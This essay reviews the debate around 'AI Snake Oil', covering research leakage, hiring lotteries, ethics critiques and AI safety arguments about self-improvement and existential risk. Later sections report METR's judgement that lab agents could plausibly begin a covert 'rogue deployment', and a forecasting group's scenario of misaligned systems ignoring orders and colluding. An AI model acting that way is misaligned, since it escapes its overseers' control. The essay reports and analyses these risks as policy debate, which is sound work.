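In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. Nearly a quarter of these come from a single review in law, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total is probably too low, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But it can't show how common leakage is in science, because it is compiled from reviews by people who found errors. Leakage doesn't prove a paper's conclusion false either. To check the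 conclusion, someone has to rerun the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for studies predicting civil war. Narayanan says he has made such errors several times in his own work and expects to make more.

Tests of generative AI have a similar problem, since a model may have seen the answers in training. Chandra and colleagues therefore asked for unpublished solutions, but some of their experts had used AI tools while solving the problems, so some solutions may still have leaked.

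### Broken institutions and lotteries

Hype helps to explain why people sell AI snake oil. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the demand for it to institutions that are "underfunded or cannot effectively perform their roles", including schools, news organizations and overworked hiring departments. They told Hendrix that snake oil helps us by drawing attention to the underlying problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most unusual remedy is a partial lottery for hiring, research grants and college admissions. The institution sets a minimum standard and draws lots among the applicants who meet it. If nobody can tell which qualified applicants will do best, a draw selects as well as any other method, costs almost nothing to run and gives applicants no reason to stuff their résumés with keywords.

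The argument for replacing a predictive ranking with a lottery is good only when the ranking is worthless. The better models in the Fragile Families contest were weak, but they could still find nearly three times as many of the neediest students as a random draw, so a tutoring programme that switched to a lottery would miss many of those students. A lottery is also unsuitable for bail, because nobody wants a court to jail people at random. Nor does a lottery create new places. A university that rejects nine applicants in ten would still reject nine in ten, though it would save the money it spends on selection software.

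The other remedies are more conventional. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to have enough money and expertise to be independent of the companies they oversee. They encourage people to organize against harmful predictive AI where they work or live. They also propose taxing AI companies to fund the arts, as compensation for the creative work the companies took without paying.

### What the AI ethics critics want instead

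Ongweso, who reviewed the book for The New Republic, doesn't dispute that predictive AI fails, but he objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the failure as a mistake. He thinks they do so partly because they leave the military out of their history. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and the CIA used it from 1960 to 1964 to identify military targets. The book doesn't discuss the RAND Corporation, a centre of Cold War military research that employed many of the field's pioneers, or the Pentagon money that set up the main university AI laboratories. Ongweso argues that this history makes the field's constant return to surveillance and prediction unsurprising.

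He then turns to institutions that are not broken, such as well-funded police departments. He thinks a tool that repeats their existing assumptions and spares them from answering for decisions suits them very well. Border agencies and armies want surveillance and control, "regardless of whether it works or not". He argues that a better-informed public will not stop these buyers, because they have not been fooled. He wants to ask who should own AI and how society should fund it, and he finds the book's proposals too modest by comparison.

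Ongweso's argument about who buys AI is stronger than his argument about its military origins. Military money also paid for the early internet, and that tells us little about what any particular website is for. The argument about police and border agencies doesn't depend on where AI came from, but Ongweso asserts what these agencies want without citing contracts or internal documents. He is also a little unfair in places. He mocks the book's statement that people who object to AI in hiring can "simply choose not to apply". The sentence is silly, but the same passage adds that similar concerns arise if many companies use the same AI.

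The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, object to treating AI as a category. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was marketing from the start. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, to tie together unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. She thinks it still makes a collection of separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point with their comparison to vehicles, but they respond by sorting AI into types, one of which they like. Bender and Hanna instead want people to drop the word and ask exactly which task someone is automating, and why.

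This is good advice for anyone buying software, and following it would have exposed the video hiring tools at once. But "purpose-built" no longer describes current language models. Astra answered questions on fluid flow, quantum matter and gravitation, from a collection so broad that Chandra and colleagues doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. Bender can still deny that the model understands physics, but these tasks no longer each need a separate system.

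Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, goes furthest. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from November 2026, she asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor calling AI "snake oil" and calling it "normal". She answers that AI still doesn't work as advertised and people have got used to the deception. She admits that this reading may be ungenerous. It is, because the book never called all AI snake oil, and the later essay uses "normal" for technologies as transformative as electricity. But her main argument doesn't depend on that reading. She argues that calling a technology normal makes its spread sound like progress that nobody chose, when people with power did choose it and others can refuse it. In *Present Company Excepted*, a post from October 2026, she notes that some school districts have already adopted moratoriums and bans. *Refusing Educational Technology*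 (Shah et al., 2026) argues more cautiously that schools should start from "robust caution with a readiness to refuse", because an unproven technology can do harm on a large scale.

Some of the book's admirers share the worry about power. Ohm, in his Jotwell review, wanted more about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, and he thinks the authors' later essays are milder on this than the book. Most of the book's cases about prediction are American, which readers elsewhere might criticize. Khan (2025), in *AI is Everywhere*, a review from New Delhi, doesn't, and she credits the authors with noticing that companies send data labelling to poorer countries while concentrating on the safety of American and European users.

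### Whether proof of failure is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they never treated failure as the only objection. They condemn face recognition for mass surveillance because it works, and they write that they do not accept leaving AI's future to "the people currently in charge". They could add that public agencies have to justify what they buy. Even a police chief who doesn't care whether a tool predicts crime has to defend the purchase at a budget hearing, and evidence that the tool doesn't work takes away his best argument.

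Their own cases suggest that this evidence is seldom enough by itself. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over the welfare fraud system, but only after the false accusations. The kidney score's planners dropped it before use because patients and doctors had a say in the design and the group spotted the bad incentive. Maryland rejected Allstate's pricing model as discriminatory rather than inaccurate, and Allstate uses it in at least ten other states.

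The hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor is a tool that US Medicare insurers use to predict how long a patient will need care. It estimated that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave after 17 days. The insurer stopped paying after those 17 days, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. An estimate that is too short saves the insurer money, so proof that it is wrong gives the insurer no reason to stop using the tool. A court or regulator would have to intervene. Ongweso is right that informing the buyer is useless here, but a regulator would still need the evidence of error that Narayanan and Kapoor want vendors to provide.

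The critics have more reason to avoid basing their objections on AI's failures when they discuss generative AI. A school that bans chatbots because they get sums wrong will have to lift the ban when chatbots get them right, but a better chatbot would not weaken the case for a ban based on Boulter's fear that children will not get the practice in thinking they need.

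## Existential risk: the book's case and the AI safety replies

AI ethics critics find *AI Snake Oil* too mild about the harm AI does now, while AI safety researchers, who worry mainly about severe harm from very capable AI, find it complacent about future risks. The safety researchers object to chapter 5, which covers existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a sympathetic review in the newsletter Understanding AI, summarizes the chapter's main claims. The chapter argues that AI becomes general gradually, with no threshold after which everything changes, and that using AI to build better AI continues a long history of automating programming. It also argues that AI will need slow, real-world experience to gain new abilities, and that people working with AI will be at least as capable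 as AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should protect likely targets, such as power plants and virus laboratories, rather than restrict AI models.

### The ladder of generality

The earliest computing machines did one job each, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers removed the need to build a new machine for every task, and machine learning removed the need to write a new program. With a pretrained language model, the user doesn't have to collect data and can describe the task in English. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a ladder of generality. They wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how many rungs were left, but that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". They regard artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "serious long-term possibility", and in the book they define it as AI that does most economically relevant tasks as well as any human.

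Progress can come in steps and still be fast. Narayanan's 2019 slides reported that experts put AGI about 50 years away and that experts tend to be too optimistic. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is at least as demanding as the book's definition. Hassabis has a commercial interest in AI, and his forecast may well be wrong. But the 2019 experts now look more likely to have been too cautious than too optimistic.

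METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has better evidence on the pace. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

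Even METR's staff have trouble predicting the pace of AI progress. One of them wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by the end of 2026, agents would probably fail less than half the time at 24-hour tasks. A model had already solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours supports the revised forecast, if the old and new tasks are comparable.

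Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can check the answer quickly. These results support the book's picture of uneven progress, though Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

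### Learning from the world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most human knowledge is tacit, so AI will eventually need "prolonged periods of learning from actual interactions with people". Driverless car prototypes, for example, improved quickly in the 2010s, but rare situations on real streets then delayed companies for years. They expect AGI to be even harder to develop, because it will have to work in society as well as in traffic.

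Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, extends this into a general account of why AI's effects will be slow. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so faster research need not bring faster change outside the laboratory. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and organizations have to learn to trust them. Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Predictive AI, for example, still relies mostly on decades-old statistical methods.

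The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the writer Scott Alexander, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks the essay focuses on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which didn't require any hospital to buy or approve anything. It also argues that AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else.

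The group also denies that learning has to be slow. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that used data as efficiently could too. A reader replied that people may have a head start. The reader's example was motorcyclists, who turn the handlebars left to go right without being taught, perhaps because evolution gave them the necessary reflexes. A machine would have to learn these. This weakens the comparison with teenagers, but it doesn't establish how much data a future system would need.

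Some delays don't depend on how efficiently an AI learns. A drug trial, for example, takes time because patients take time to recover or die. But AI research happens mostly on computers, inside companies that can use a new model the day it is ready, so the book's argument that experience is slow to gain is weakest for AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The worry about recursive self-improvement is that AI will help build better AI, which will then help even more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have been doing this for decades. Compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, spared programmers from writing in ones and zeros, and generative AI goes further by translating English into code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to keep increasing gradually.

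The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years of its 2025 reply, and to produce AI so capable that the essay's calculations no longer matter. It agrees that the change will be gradual, but points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the change will be, and the book's history of compilers doesn't settle that.

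In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology account is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but he was not losing sleep over it. This is not a reversal, since the 2025 essay had already allowed that self-improvement in AI methods was possible, but it does make the essay's main prediction conditional on something outsiders can watch for. The word "discontinuity" is a problem, though, because the self-improvement loop his critics fear would be continuous.

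The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarizes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

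The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. The safety commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away. But he grants that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, that one model jumped ahead and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

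Evidence from the other companies is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

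Each company was describing itself, a problem that METR's small pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The experiment compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI on a whole laboratory.

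If the pace of progress doubles once, it will not necessarily double again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages, in which better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and extra labour may eventually achieve little without more chips. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

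Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people have long automated parts of programming. But no compiler could take over a three-hour research task, and a large speed-up at even one leading company makes that history a poor guide to the next few years.

### People with AI against AI alone

Safety researchers often compare a future AI's power over people with people's power over chimpanzees. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that humans owe their power mainly to technology, since prehistoric people had modern brains but little more control over their surroundings than animals had. They argue that AI, as another technology, makes people more powerful, and they see "no reason to think that AI acting alone" will be more capable than people with AI's help.

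This assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. The AI Futures Project points out that if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, the defender has no protection. In the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems ignore their orders and make a deal with each other. The group concedes that people might defend themselves if only some systems were misaligned. An AI that works many times faster than people would also gain by not waiting for them.

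Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers can do little in advance to align a superintelligent system, because nobody can test a method for doing so before one exists. They have more confidence in auditing AI and monitoring what it does. The AI Futures Project also wants monitoring while AI is near human level, but compares relying on it later to running a spy agency that secures its computers and never asks whether its staff work for the enemy.

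The same worries apply to AI that companies already use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents working there had the means and a reason to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without any human knowing. This doesn't mean that any agent did so, and such a deployment would fall far short of taking over the world. But the judgment gives companies a reason not to assume that their AI will act in their interests.

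In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A separate METR review from November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged the risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The low current risk gives Narayanan and Kapoor's case some support, but METR attributed it mainly to the models' limited abilities, and models are becoming more capable.

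### Defending the target

Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice doesn't depend on whether they are right about superintelligence. Laboratories can already make dangerous viruses, so Narayanan and Kapoor want better protection against leaks and controls on the materials needed to engineer a virus, whether or not AI makes the work easier. In cybersecurity, they note that hackers have long had automated tools for finding bugs, but defenders use the same tools to find and fix the bugs first. They think these tools have improved security on balance.

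Recent attacks test this optimism. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

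That supports the advice to strengthen defences and shows how hard it is to control models once people can download them, but it does not show that defenders are winning. An organization that has put off basic security for years has less time to catch up when attacks become cheap. This strategy also works less well for biology, because vaccines take much longer to produce and distribute than software patches.

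The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because both want transparency from AI companies, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They disagree about limiting the development or spread of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

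Two months before the book came out, Narayanan and Kapoor challenged a common argument for such limits. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a probability nobody can justify. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use, along with the frequency of small asteroid impacts, to estimate the risk of large ones. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, and they differ enormously.

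In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whom to believe either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough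 under either rule, or about a thousand if every event had less than a 1% chance. So we can identify forecasters who exaggerate rare risks, but we might still learn little about AI from their skill with other rare events.

A rough number can still be useful. People mean different things by "unlikely", and a percentage at least makes their disagreement visible. It can also show when opinion is shifting. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it happened. War is much easier to forecast than extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. For AI, a policymaker may learn most by asking what event would change a forecaster's mind, such as an AI-enabled attack that shut down a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones.

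The stronger objection is that uncertainty about existential risk also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if it is high. The AI Futures Project compares their attitude to that of some people in early 2020, who dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative because it had not yet happened.

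Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, especially for something as drastic as stopping AI development, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. They also have good reason to distrust the usual cost-benefit calculation, because it can justify almost any policy on the basis of a guess. Even the forecasting specialists' 0.38%, multiplied by eight billion lives, comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

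### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Whether warnings of extinction mislead the public is a separate question from whether they are true. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the critics who say the warnings flatter AI companies. Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru add that they can also excuse the companies. Their essay in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？*, argues that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the maker to its product. They attribute recent hacking incidents to poor security. Blaming a model does let its owner off too lightly. But a company can also be at fault for failing to control a system, and METR's finding about rogue deployments suggests that such a failure is possible.

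The other complaint is that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

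This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one danger makes people forget another. It does not show whether one danger crowds out another in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. Amber Sinha, who writes about technology policy, argued in September 2026 that safety fears had taken over public debate about AI. That could be true even if every reader still cared about discrimination and surveillance.

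There was little evidence in 2025 that extinction fears had drawn money or legislation away from present harms. The AI Futures Project cited more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft alone, compared with its rough estimate of 125 alignment researchers across all companies. It also said that most American state bills on AI concerned matters such as bias, privacy and child pornography, and that no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had yet passed. The group wants more attention for its own cause, and public debate has changed since. But the claim that extinction fears have displaced other work still needs evidence of funding or laws that were lost.
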